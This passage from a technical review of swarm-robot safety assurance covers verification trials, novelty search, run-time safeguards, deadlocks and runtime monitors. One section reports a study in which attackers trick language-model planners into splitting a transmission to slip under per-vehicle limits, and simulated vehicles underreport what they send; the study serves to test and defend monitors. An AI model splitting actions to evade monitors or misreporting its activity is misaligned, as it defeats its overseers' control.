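- Formal models, built from the data of both simulations, went through a model checker called PRISM, which can calculate the probability of an event. The team wrote about 55 properties for it to check.
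- Real robots ran five times, while overhead cameras tracked their positions.

Each simulation and real trial covered 200 seconds. To avoid state explosion, the formal models count the robots in each state, such as searching or avoiding an obstacle, without tracking individual robots. With six states and 50 robots, this reduces the number of combinations from 8 × 10³⁸ to about 3.5 million.

Both simulations and the real trials showed robots violating the fire-exit requirement. The counterexample from the low-fidelity data had a robot in the red zone by step 11 of 200. But the real robots spent much longer in the restricted zones than the high-fidelity simulation had predicted:

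| Situation | High-fidelity simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

The low-fidelity simulation was further off. The formal model built from its data had a robot in the red zone in only 14 of 200 steps, compared with 46 in the model built from high-fidelity data. Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the discrepancies to the robots' random movement, to small inaccuracies that add up over a trial, and to differences in how each level implements the robots' controllers. Five real trials are too few to separate these causes. Still, the time in the red zone increased with each step towards reality, so a swarm that only just passed in simulation might well fail in the hall.

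The agreement between the levels is good evidence that the swarm needs changing. If every level had found no violation, that would have been weaker evidence that the swarm was safe. The formal models were not an independent check, since they used averaged data from the simulations, and five real-robot trials without a violation would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The real-robot trials also tested only the fire-exit requirement.

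The low-fidelity data showed that the robots spent more time avoiding obstacles than doing their jobs, a problem the team had not set out to find. All the robots could end up busy without making progress. The researchers plan to add random time limits to the avoidance behaviour, and suggest a radio beacon to keep robots away from the exit.

Few swarm studies include realistic trials. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) surveyed 330 recent papers on swarm control, verification and task management. Only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and 1% included one with more than three drones.

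### Searching for behaviour that nobody has thought of

Researchers use simulations and proofs to answer questions they already have, and novelty search to find behaviour that nobody has thought of. Novelty search is a program that looks for results unlike those it has already found.

*Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for different behaviours in a group of eight small robots. Each robot's controller is a set of four numbers: its forward speed and turning speed when it sees another robot, and the same two speeds when it does not. The program simulates the robots with a given controller and makes a video of the result. A neural network, trained on 6,000 other videos, turns the video into a list of 512 numbers, so that similar behaviours get similar lists. A behaviour's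 novelty is the average distance between its list and those of the 15 most similar behaviours found so far. The program tests 50 controllers in each of 100 generations, keeping and varying the most novel ones. It then sorts all 5,000 results into ten clusters and returns one example from each.

Across three searches, this method found three recognisable group behaviours: gathering, spreading out, and following one another in a circle. An older method that used five hand-written markers never found the spreading behaviour, because those markers barely distinguished it from random movement. The choice of markers can therefore cause a search to miss a behaviour.

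Mattson and colleagues then tried 30 controllers from the two methods on real robots. About 70% produced the expected behaviour the first time, and 90% did so within three attempts. This success depended on adjusting the simulator to match the robots' measured speed, sensing and friction. With the unadjusted simulator, only 5 of 18 controllers worked within three attempts. The unadjusted simulator also produced two behaviours, milling and sliding along the walls, that the real robots could not perform because they got stuck where the simulated robots slipped past.

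An assurer would need to change the method in several ways. Mattson and colleagues made the simulated robots less capable than the real ones, so that whatever they found would work in practice. That helps when looking for useful behaviour, but a search for hazards could miss something that only the more capable real robots can do. About half of the returned controllers went into a category called "random", which includes robots that crash into walls or stand still. The team did not test these on real robots, though they may be the most important results for an assurer. A rare hazard could also be lost when the program reduces 5,000 results to ten. The search varied the controller and kept the arena the same, but an assurer usually starts with one controller and needs to vary the room, the number of robots and their faults.

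Other researchers use large AI models to recognise new behaviour. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a model trained on images and captions to search several kinds of simulation, including flocks of bird-like objects. Their system can look for a varied set of results, and it found unfamiliar flocking patterns. It can also look for a result that matches a written description, so an assurer could use it to search for a hazard such as a crowd at a door, but would have to think of the hazard first. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) builds on this work.

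A novelty score, like the markers for milling, does not show whether a behaviour is wanted. For example, gathering in the middle of the room may help staff collect the robots after an event, but break the cloakroom's limit on stationary robots during the event. Someone has to compare each discovery with the requirements, and add a new requirement if it reveals a harm nobody had considered.

AI models may help sort the results, but there is reason to be cautious about letting them replace people. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) repeated Picbreeder, in which people evolved images by choosing the ones they liked, but used AI models to make the choices. The resulting images were clearly different from those people produced. Judging which pictures are interesting is different from judging which swarm behaviours are dangerous, but the experiment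 shows that changing the judge can change what a search finds.

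## Setting a behavioural envelope and keeping the system inside it

No search is certain to find every behaviour of a swarm or a learning system, so some behaviours will appear for the first time in service. To prepare for these without judging each one, engineers can fix a behavioural envelope, a region of states within which the system is unrestricted, and add a safeguard that acts when the system is about to leave it. Stock exchanges apply the same principle when they set price bands for shares.

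The safeguard works whether or not anyone knows how a behaviour arose. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that it can supervise any main controller, including a human pilot or a neural network. Engineers don't have to verify the safeguard again when they change the main controller, and verifying it gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

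### Safe states and recoverable states

The safe set contains every state that meets the safety requirements at that moment. A system can be in a safe state and still be certain to cause harm. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car moving at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall has not hit it yet, but no driver could stop the car in time.

The recoverable set is smaller than the safe set and contains only the states from which a fallback controller can keep the system safe from then on. A fallback controller is a simple, verified controller that takes over from the main one and, for example, brakes to a stop. It must take over before the system leaves the recoverable set, because it may be too late once the system reaches the edge of the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues use different names, calling the larger set the constraint set and the smaller one the safe set.

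Suppose a robot drives at 1 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and must stay at least 1 metre away from it. The robot takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 1 × 0.5 + 1² ÷ (2 × 1) = 1 metre

At full speed, the fallback must therefore take over when the robot is 2 metres from the obstacle. At 1.5 metres, the robot is still in the safe set but not in the recoverable set. A slower robot may go closer. At 0.5 m/s it needs only 0.375 metres to stop, so the fallback can wait until the gap is 1.375 metres.

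Delay and uncertainty enlarge the gap:

| Conditions, at 1 m/s | Gap at which the fallback must take over |
|---|---|
| As above | 2 m |
| The distance sensor may overstate the gap by 0.2 m | 2.2 m |
| The reaction time is 1 second | 2.5 m |
| A slippery floor may halve the braking | 2.5 m |
| All three problems together | 3.2 m |
| The obstacle is an identical robot approaching at 1 m/s | 3 m |

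A robot that starts 4 metres from the obstacle can drive freely for 2 metres in the first case, but for only 0.8 metres if all three problems are possible. The engineers have to allow for the worst conditions they cannot rule out, even if the floor turns out to be dry and the sensor accurate. A safeguard is sound if it blocks all unsafe behaviour, and it is more permissive the more safe behaviour it allows. Uncertainty makes a sound safeguard less permissive, so better sensors and faster reactions leave more room for useful emergent behaviour.

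The fallback also needs a safe state to end in. A ground robot can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot, so its fallback may be to fly in circles. Even a ground robot must not stop in some places, such as in front of a cloakroom's fire exit, so the engineers would have to exclude every state from which the fallback would stop it there.

For simple systems, engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance. For complex ones, the safeguard can simulate the fallback from the current state while the system runs, and check that the simulated path stays safe and ends in a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

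### Simplex and run-time assurance

The Simplex architecture is a general design for switching to a fallback. The slides *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* trace it to Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s and 2000s. A main controller, which may be too complex to verify, does the work while a fallback controller calculates a safe command. A monitor decides which controller's command reaches the machine.

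*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance (2017)* describes one switching rule. At every step, the monitor checks whether the system would stay safe if the main controller acted for one more step and the fallback acted from then on. If so, the main controller's command goes through. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. A system that starts in the recoverable set stays in it, because each command either leads to another recoverable state or comes from the fallback, which by definition keeps the system recoverable.

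*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems (2020)* describes a simpler rule, which is to shrink the recoverable set by a margin and switch whenever the system is outside the smaller set. The margin depends on how fast the state can change and how often the monitor checks it. For a robot moving at 1 m/s and checked every 0.1 seconds, the margin would be 0.1 metres.

The designers also need a rule for switching back to the main controller. If it regains control as soon as the danger has passed, it may head straight for the boundary again, and control may alternate rapidly between it and the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues note that this can wear out the machinery and be unpleasant for passengers. Designers can instead keep the fallback in charge until a further condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a person assessing the problem. This avoids the rapid switching but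 interrupts the system's work for longer.

*Certified Control (2021)* describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777. A complex controller provides high performance, and a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

Simplex protects only against faults in the main controller, so a faulty monitor or fallback can still cause an accident. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the fallback in advance. Its monitor checks each path that the fallback proposes as safe. If the latest proposal fails the check, the system can follow the last path that passed. With this method, simulated groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe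 commands.

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), published by the standards body ASTM in 2021, offers run-time assurance as an alternative to showing at the design stage that a complex function meets its safety requirements. A safety monitor observes the aircraft and can replace the complex function with a recovery function. An aircraft may have several recovery functions, and these can conflict. For example, the turn that avoids a collision may take the aircraft into a no-fly zone, so the designers have to decide which danger takes priority.

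The US Air Force's ground-collision avoidance system for the F-16 shows how run-time assurance works in service. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

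That system's requirements ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The developers therefore asked pilots to dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they decided that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Even a sound safeguard may protect nobody if it interferes so often that its users switch it off.

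### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor replaces the main controller's command entirely, but a control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive throughout the set that the engineers want the system to stay in. For the robot and the obstacle, they could use

h = distance to the obstacle − 1 metre

The safeguard accepts only commands that satisfy

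dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive number that the engineers choose. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it must fall, and at zero it cannot fall at all. If h starts at h(0), after time t it is at least h(0) × e^(−γt), which is never negative.

If the robot's speed towards the obstacle is v, then h falls at rate v, and the condition becomes v ≤ γh. With γ = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s when it is 2 metres away and up to 0.5 m/s when it is 1.5 metres away. At 1 metre, it may not approach any further.

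A larger γ is more permissive, but *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is also more short-sighted. With γ = 2, the robot could keep up its full speed of 1 m/s until it was 1.5 metres away. To satisfy the condition after that, it would have to brake at 2 m/s², twice what it can do. With γ = 1, it never has to brake harder than 1 m/s², which it can just manage if it reacts instantly. The engineers therefore have to choose h and γ to suit the machine's brakes and delays.

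The safeguard, often called a safety filter, then solves a small optimisation problem at every step. If û is the main controller's intended command, the filter finds the command u that

minimises ‖u − û‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh and the limits of the motors

The filter picks the permitted command closest to the intended one. Suppose the robot is 1.4 metres from a wall, γ is 1, and the main controller's command is 1 m/s forwards and 0.5 m/s to the left. The condition limits the forward speed to 0.4 m/s but does not restrict sideways movement. The filter's command is therefore 0.4 m/s forwards and 0.5 m/s to the left, and the robot can continue along the wall.

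A robot in a group needs one such condition for each neighbour. If it can satisfy each condition separately but not all of them together, the optimisation problem has no solution. Whether a solution exists depends partly on how two robots divide the work of avoiding a collision. An equal split is simple, but one of the robots may have less room to manoeuvre. In *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, Sah and Keshavan (2026) choose the split that leaves the robot with the least room as much as possible. In simulations, this reduced the share of steps with no solution from roughly 50% to 6.2%, and the number of runs with a safety violation from 118 to 24 out of 160.

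### A test with thirty robots

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine barrier functions with a fallback in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation*. They simulated teams of 10, 20 and 30 robots that had to cross an open area about 11 metres square to reach their goals. The five types of robot had different abilities. For example, some could turn on the spot, others steered like cars, and one type could not reverse.

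At each step, barrier functions produce an intended command for every robot, and the robot's own braking manoeuvre serves as the fallback. The filter blends the two:

command = fallback + λ × (intended − fallback)

At λ = 1 the robot carries out the intended command, and at λ = 0 it brakes fully. The filter tries values from 1 down to 0 and stops at the first one that, after one step with the blended commands, still lets every pair of nearby robots brake to a standstill without coming too close. All robots in a connected group of neighbours use the same λ.

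Kim and colleagues ran 50 trials for each team size and compared the filter with other methods. With 30 robots, the results were:

| Method | Robots that arrived | Robots that arrived without a violation | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new filter | 85.6% | 85.6% | 0% |
| The same filter with one braking model for all types | 75.8% | 74.9% | 28% |
| Barrier functions without the filter | 90.2% | 79.5% | 86% |
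| Barrier functions based on simulated fallbacks | 60.5% | 58.1% | 84% |
| Treating neighbours as worst-case obstacles | 6.7% | 5.1% | 100% |

A violation means that two robots came closer than the required separation, not necessarily that they collided. Without the filter, slightly more robots arrived, but most trials had a violation. With worst-case assumptions about every neighbour, very few robots arrived and every trial had violations.

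When each robot chose its own λ instead of sharing one, 26 of the 50 trials with 30 robots included a pair whose choices each passed the robot's own test but failed when combined. Altmann and colleagues found the same gap between local and global specifications in their gridworlds. Sharing λ removed these failures, but the robots braked fully in 8.6% of the steps in which they had close neighbours, up from 0.7%.

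By the rule of three, 50 trials without a violation show only that the violation rate is below about 6%. Kim and colleagues also proved that the robots in their model stay far enough apart at every control update, provided that each pair is recoverable when the two robots first come near each other. In a small physical test, five robots crossed a shared space at up to 0.3 m/s and reached their goals without a collision, whereas there was one collision when the robots used the barrier functions alone. The proof does not guarantee that the robots reach their goals. In the trials with 30 robots, about one robot in seven did not do so within the 50-second limit.

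### When the safeguard causes a deadlock

Safety filters can themselves cause emergent failures. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, proved that filters based on barrier functions can bring robots to a permanent standstill before they reach their goals. Each robot's filter works as designed and no robots collide, so the system meets its safety property, but it violates the liveness property that every robot eventually arrives.

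In their simplest case, two robots face each other on a straight line, and each one's goal lies beyond the other robot. Each main controller sets a velocity straight towards the goal, in proportion to the distance left. The robots must stay at least a distance D apart, and the barrier function is

h = (distance between the robots)² − D²

At the start of the encounter the robots are far apart, and both filters pass the intended velocities unchanged. Then one robot's condition begins to limit its speed. Finally both conditions apply, and the robots approach more and more slowly until the distance between them settles at D.

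If D is 1 metre and γ is 1 per second, each robot may approach at 0.375 m/s when they are 2 metres apart, at about 0.05 m/s at 1.1 metres, and not at all at 1 metre. Neither robot can go round the other, because both intended velocities lie along the line between them. The filter selects the nearest permitted command, and nothing in the problem favours left or right.

Grover and colleagues describe the standstill as a balance of forces. The main controller pulls the robot towards its goal, and each neighbour at exactly the distance D pushes it away. The robot stops when

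pull towards the goal + push from the neighbours = 0

Suppose the goal is 3 metres ahead and the main controller commands 0.5 m/s for each metre left, which gives 1.5 m/s forwards. The other robot is at distance D, so the filter adds 1.5 m/s backwards, and the resulting velocity is zero. Commanding a higher speed doesn't help, because the filter's correction increases with it. Grover and colleagues proved that robots in this arrangement reach a deadlock however strongly each controller drives its robot forwards.

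All these deadlocks lie on the boundary of the safe set, because only neighbours at the minimum distance push on a robot. Robots in this model can change velocity instantly, but Grover, Liu and Sycara had already found the same balance for robots with limited acceleration in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems* (2019).

Two robots need almost perfect alignment to get stuck. Grover and colleagues proved that their deadlocked states have measure zero, so a state picked at random has zero probability of being one of them. Sensor noise made the alignment hard to achieve with real robots, and the team had to place the two robots in a simulated deadlock to test a remedy. But three real robots got stuck when they approached a common centre from the corners of a triangle, and someone had to intervene. The number of possible deadlock arrangements also grows quickly, from 4 for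 three robots to 18 for four and at least 2 million for ten.

The consequences could be worse in a cloakroom, where a narrow doorway or corridor can keep robots waiting in line. Robots stopped by their collision filters would count towards the limit on stationary robots.

A filter can also keep h positive while causing other quantities in the system to grow without limit. Choi and colleagues found that this happens with some barrier functions that satisfy their own condition, and they set out further conditions that engineers can check to prevent it.

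### Ways to prevent or end a deadlock

Since symmetry causes many deadlocks, most remedies make one robot move differently from the others. The easiest is to add small random movements. Chandra, Zinage and colleagues (2023), in *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, note that this works for many robots without a central controller, but lengthens their paths. Grover and colleagues object that the robots may get stuck again and that the random movements may be unsafe.

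Grover and colleagues instead let the robots detect the deadlock and rotate around each other, keeping the distance D, until they have swapped places and each has a clear path to its goal. They proved that two robots using this method reach their goals without getting stuck again, and demonstrated it with three. Fixed rules of this kind, such as always passing on the right, often fail to extend beyond three robots. Another option is to give robots priorities by having them cross in order of arrival or bid for the right to go first, although a first-come rule can cause long waits when many arrive together.

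It may be better to prevent the deadlock, as people do when one of them slows slightly before a doorway. Chandra and colleagues built a controller that slightly changes the robots' speeds before they meet, and tested it on real robots in a doorway, a hallway and a corridor crossing. It runs on each robot separately, except that a central auction breaks the tie when two speeds are exactly equal.

In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (November 2026), Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou built the order of crossing into the optimisation. Their robots drive along fixed, straight corridors that meet in a conflict zone, which only one robot may occupy at a time. The size of the zone depends on the robots' stopping distances. One central controller calculates all the accelerations together, balancing each robot's intended acceleration against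 a table of preferences about which robot should yield to which. The robots can cross in a different order if circumstances change, because the preferences do not fix the order.

The proof that this prevents deadlock considers the case where every robot has stopped. The barrier condition then no longer affects the choice of acceleration, because changing a stationary robot's acceleration has no immediate effect on h. The choice depends only on the intended accelerations and the preferences. If every main controller commands forward motion and one robot has priority over all the others, the calculation gives at least one robot a positive acceleration, so the robots cannot all remain stopped. To keep the crossing safe, the controller uses a larger margin around the centre, set at 4 metres in the simulations for robots with a radius of 1 metre.

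Rostomyan and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, with two robots. Both started from rest, 30 metres from the centre, with a target speed of 3 m/s. The robot with priority crossed first, and reversing the preferences reversed the order. The robots did not collide. In another run, the robot with priority failed and made an emergency stop 10 metres before the centre, and the other robot crossed first.

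These results are promising for warehouses with fixed corridors, but less so for swarms, because swarms are meant to work without a central controller and robots in a cloakroom do not keep to straight lines. The proof covers any number of robots, but it shows only that they cannot all get stuck before any has crossed. It also assumes that the robots carry out their commands. If a robot breaks down inside the conflict zone, the other safely stops at the edge but may wait there indefinitely. A deadline like the one for cloakroom robots would at least let a monitor detect the wait.

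## Monitoring a running system for harmful change

A runtime monitor is a program that observes a running system and reports whether a requirement holds, is violated or cannot be judged. It can reveal problems that a collision filter does not prevent, such as robots that wait at a crossing indefinitely, and can also flag behaviour that nobody saw in testing. A monitor only reports problems, so a person, a fallback controller or another safeguard has to act on them.

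### Hazards, anomalies and broken assumptions

A hazard monitor checks whether the system meets a stated requirement. In the cloakroom, it could count the robots standing still outside the delivery site and raise an alarm when they reach 10% of the swarm. It misses any harm that the requirements do not cover. An anomaly monitor may catch such a harm because it flags departures from a record of the system's usual behaviour, but it also flags harmless departures. If the robots form lanes for the first time, it raises an alarm even though the lanes violate no requirement.

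Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, suggests building the record of usual behaviour from tests, because developers correct the faults that tests reveal. A later departure from the record may come from a fault or from a situation that nobody tested. Where an untested situation is more likely, Rushby recommends logging the anomaly without intervening. Developers can then use the log to see what else they should test.

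Intervening on an anomaly can be dangerous. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were struggling to regain control of their Airbus A300, which was rolling at more than 40 degrees a second. The display software treated this very unusual but correct reading as implausible and reset itself, which blanked the pilots' screens.

A monitor can also take its standard of normal behaviour from the swarm itself, so that a robot moving much more slowly than its neighbours stands out. O'Keeffe (2024), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, points out that this approach adapts to new conditions but cannot easily detect a fault that affects most of the robots. For example, dust may gradually slow all of them, so that slow movement becomes the norm. An emergent failure also becomes the norm if it involves most of the group at once, as crowding at an exit may.

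Rushby also proposes monitoring the assumptions of the assurance case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Part of such an argument can take the form

A₁, A₂, …, A*ₙ*, S ⊢ R

which means that if assumptions A₁ to A*ₙ* are true, design S provably meets requirement R. Engineers can then monitor each assumption that they are able to check. The case for the cloakroom might assume, for instance, that every guest carries a device that lets the robots locate them. A guest without one may be in no danger if no robots are nearby, so a broken assumption is a warning and not proof of harm. Still, the warning is more specific than an anomaly alarm, because it identifies which part of the safety argument no longer applies. Robots that form lanes would not set it off unless the argument assumed that they never do.

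A monitor cannot check some assumptions directly. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, moved violently several times because its autopilot was responding to essentially random data. The unit that supplied the data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but its restart procedure assumed that at most one was faulty. Rushby notes that a direct check was not feasible, since a system often cannot tell which of its components are faulty. An anomaly monitor might have helped. *SAFER* (2023) combines anomaly detection with requirements checking for systems with emergent behaviour.

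### From a requirement to a verdict

To build a hazard monitor, engineers work out which finite sequences of events prove a violation. In the small cloakroom trial, only one robot at a time could be in the amber zone around the fire exit. The sequence "enter, enter" proves a violation, but "enter, leave, enter" does not. The monitor can count the robots in the zone, adding 1 for each entry and subtracting 1 for each exit, and report a violation if the count reaches 2. It therefore doesn't have to store the whole history. Software tools can generate monitors like this from a formal requirement.

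After each event, the monitor gives one of three verdicts:

- False, if the requirement fails whatever happens next.
- True, if the requirement holds whatever happens next.
- Unknown, if the outcome still depends on later events.

The verdict on the requirement "this robot returns within an hour" is unknown while the robot is out and time remains, and then becomes true or false. The verdict on the amber-zone requirement can never become true while the swarm is running, because a second robot could still enter later. The verdict on a liveness property such as "this robot eventually returns" can never become false. Some requirements can never receive either verdict.

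Engineers must also decide which part of the system each requirement should describe. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge had generated the right commands for the pumps, but a fault prevented it from sending them. Rushby argues that monitoring the computer's own detailed requirements would not have revealed the problem, because those requirements were faulty. A rule about the whole aircraft, such as "the pumps run at least once an hour" or a minimum fuel level for each tank that feeds an engine, could have revealed it.

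### Harm that no single drone can detect

A group can break a limit while each member keeps to its own. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, simulated reconnaissance missions by three drones and a ground vehicle, whose actions language models plan. In one scenario, each vehicle may transmit up to 500 bytes in a given period, and the whole swarm may transmit up to 900 so that it is harder to detect. If an attacker tricks the planners into sharing out a transmission of 1,200 bytes, the result depends on how many vehicles take part:

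| Vehicles sharing the transmission | Bytes from each | Over the individual limit? | Over the swarm's limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 400 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 300 | No | Yes |
| 6 | 200 | No | Yes |

Kekatos and colleagues therefore put a monitor on each vehicle, one at each squad's coordinator, and a mission monitor above them that combines all the reports. In their main attack scenario, the swarm exceeded its transmission limit, assembled a forbidden set of information about a protected site, and sent a drone into a sensitive zone without authorisation. The mission monitor detected all three violations and identified the vehicles involved, while the monitors on the vehicles detected none.

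They also tested how well noisy measurements reveal that a mission is over the limit. They generated 400 missions with total transmissions between 500 and 1,300 bytes, divided each total among four vehicles, and added random error to every measurement. Each method's score is the probability that a randomly chosen mission over the limit has a higher reading than a randomly chosen mission within it. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The sum of the four measurements scored 0.96, but a single vehicle's measurement scored 0.50.

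The second figure depends on how the simulation divided the totals. If each vehicle had always sent exactly a quarter of the total, one measurement with the same error would have scored about 0.86, because a high reading from one vehicle would mean high readings from the others too. A single robot can therefore sometimes estimate what the group is doing, but only if it knows how the group divides the work, and an attacker who controls that division can make the estimate worthless.

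Missing reports are another problem for group-level monitors. If four vehicles send 300 bytes each and jamming blocks one vehicle's report, the other three add up to 900 bytes, which is within the limit. A monitor that counts the silent vehicle as zero will wrongly report "no violation". Kekatos and colleagues number the messages so that a gap reveals a loss, and use a central clock to detect when a vehicle has gone silent. If any evidence is missing, the mission monitor changes "no violation" to "unknown". Here "unknown" means that the monitor lacks data about the past, whereas for the returning robot it meant that the future was still open.

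The monitor can still report a violation when data are missing if the remaining data prove it. If three vehicles have sent 1,000 bytes between them, nothing the fourth sends can reduce the total. Kekatos and colleagues extend this reasoning to the rule about the sensitive zone, but it is less secure there, because a permitted entry looks like a violation if the authorisation message is lost. The monitor should therefore report "unknown" in that case too.

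In the main attack scenario, Kekatos and colleagues compared their monitor with an ordinary central monitor under three conditions: no faults, one lost message, and one jammed vehicle. The ordinary monitor wrongly cleared three violations, while theirs reported all three as unknown. In 500 random missions with a lost message, the ordinary monitor always missed the violation and theirs never wrongly cleared one. They caution that these tests check the logic of the design and do not measure its accuracy in actual use. The tests also assume that the vehicles report honestly. When the simulated vehicles reported 800 bytes but sent 1,200, only an independent radio receiver detected the excess.

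Operators also have to decide how long a silence must last before the monitor treats it as missing data. With a 2-second limit, ordinary communication delays caused about 2.9 false warnings per mission. A 5-second limit reduced this to about 0.5. A 10-second limit eliminated false warnings, but the monitor then took about 9 seconds to detect real jamming.

### Detecting a change without defining it

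Change-point detection is a form of anomaly monitoring that tries to identify when a stream of data begins to behave differently. It can detect small changes because it adds up evidence over time. *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting when members of a group start to move in a newly coordinated way.

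The method takes a short window of data and finds the few directions in which the measurements vary most. It then gives each observation a score Z for how strongly it lies along those directions. When movements become coordinated in a new way, the measurements begin to vary together and Z rises. The method keeps a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1)) + Z(t) − Δ

The constant Δ lies between the average score before the change and the average score after it. Suppose the averages are 2 and 4, and Δ is 3. Before the change, the total tends to fall by 1 at each step and keeps restarting from zero. After the change, it tends to rise by 1 at each step, so it takes about 30 steps to reach an alarm threshold of 30.

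A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but delays detection. Engineers measure false alarms by the average run length, the average time until an alarm when nothing has changed. In a simulation with ten measurements and an average run length of 5,000 observations, the method needed about 87 observations to detect a change, compared with about 20 for a method given the exact change in advance.

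Lee and colleagues also applied the method to recordings of four outdoor flights by 30 drones. Every 0.2 seconds, they calculated the drones' positions and velocities relative to the centre of the flock and adjusted for the flock's size. They then compared the time when the running total grew fastest with the time of the largest physical change, which they calculated separately from the flock's spacing, speed, shape and alignment:

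| Flight | Fastest growth of the total | Largest physical change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s, diagonal | 955 s | 962 s | 7 s before |
| 6 m/s, circular | 1,028 s | 1,037 s | 8 s before |
| 8 m/s, circular | 892 s | 929 s | 37 s before |
| 6 m/s, with obstacles | 918 s | 509 s | 409 s after |

The first three flights suggest that the method responds to real changes in the flock, but they do not show that it would have given a warning, because the researchers picked the peaks after the flights and did not set an alarm threshold. Each score also uses the following 5 seconds of data, so the leads of 7 and 8 seconds would shrink to 2 or 3 in live use. For the flight with obstacles, Lee and colleagues suggest that the flock went through several phases of disturbance rather than one abrupt change.

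The method does not show whether a change is harmful. During the 6 m/s circular flight, the drones' alignment fell sharply around the peak, but a flock can lose alignment because it is breaking up or because it is turning safely. The method can also miss harmful behaviour that leaves the formation intact. Because the calculation removes the movement of the flock's centre, an orderly flock could fly into a forbidden area without raising the total. A change-point alarm is therefore most useful as a reason to check the requirements, and a separate hazard monitor is needed to track the flock's location.

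### Why most alarms can be false

When harmful events are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a swarm once a minute and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks. A harmful event happens once in 100 days, and the monitor has a 95% chance of detecting it. In 100 days the monitor makes 100 × 1,440 = 144,000 checks, so on average there are

false alarms: 144,000 × 0.001 = 144

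real alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

share of alarms that are real: 0.95 ÷ (144 + 0.95) = 0.66%

The staff would have to investigate about 150 false alarms for every real one, and might soon stop taking them seriously. Better detection hardly helps, because the false alarms come from the many minutes in which nothing harmful happens:

| Change to the monitor | False alarms in 100 days | Share of alarms that are real |
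|---|---|---|
| None | 144 | 0.66% |
| It detects every harmful event | 144 | 0.69% |
| False alarms in 0.01% of checks | 14.4 | 6.2% |
| False alarms in 0.001% of checks | 1.4 | 40% |
| One check an hour | 2.4 | 28% |
| An alarm only after two positive checks in a row | 0.14 | 86% |

Hourly checks may come too late, and they miss any event that begins and ends between them. The last row assumes errors in successive checks are independent, so two false results in a row happen only once in a million pairs. It also allows for a lower detection rate of about 90%. Errors are rarely independent in practice, because a harmless surprise such as a new lane may last an hour and set off an anomaly monitor at every check.

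The change-point method avoids some of this difficulty by accumulating evidence. In simulations with ten measurements, Lee and colleagues made false alarms 20 times rarer, and with a retuned window the average detection delay rose only from about 87 to 104 observations. But the threshold has to suit how long the system will run. In another of their tests, on 100 simulated agents moving in a mill, they allowed one false alarm every 500 seconds on average, which would add up to more than 170 over a full day.

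The operators can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. The system might only log an anomaly, but alert a member of staff to a broken assumption and stop the robots after a proven violation. A false alarm then causes little disruption unless it comes from the monitor that can stop the swarm.

### Trading halts

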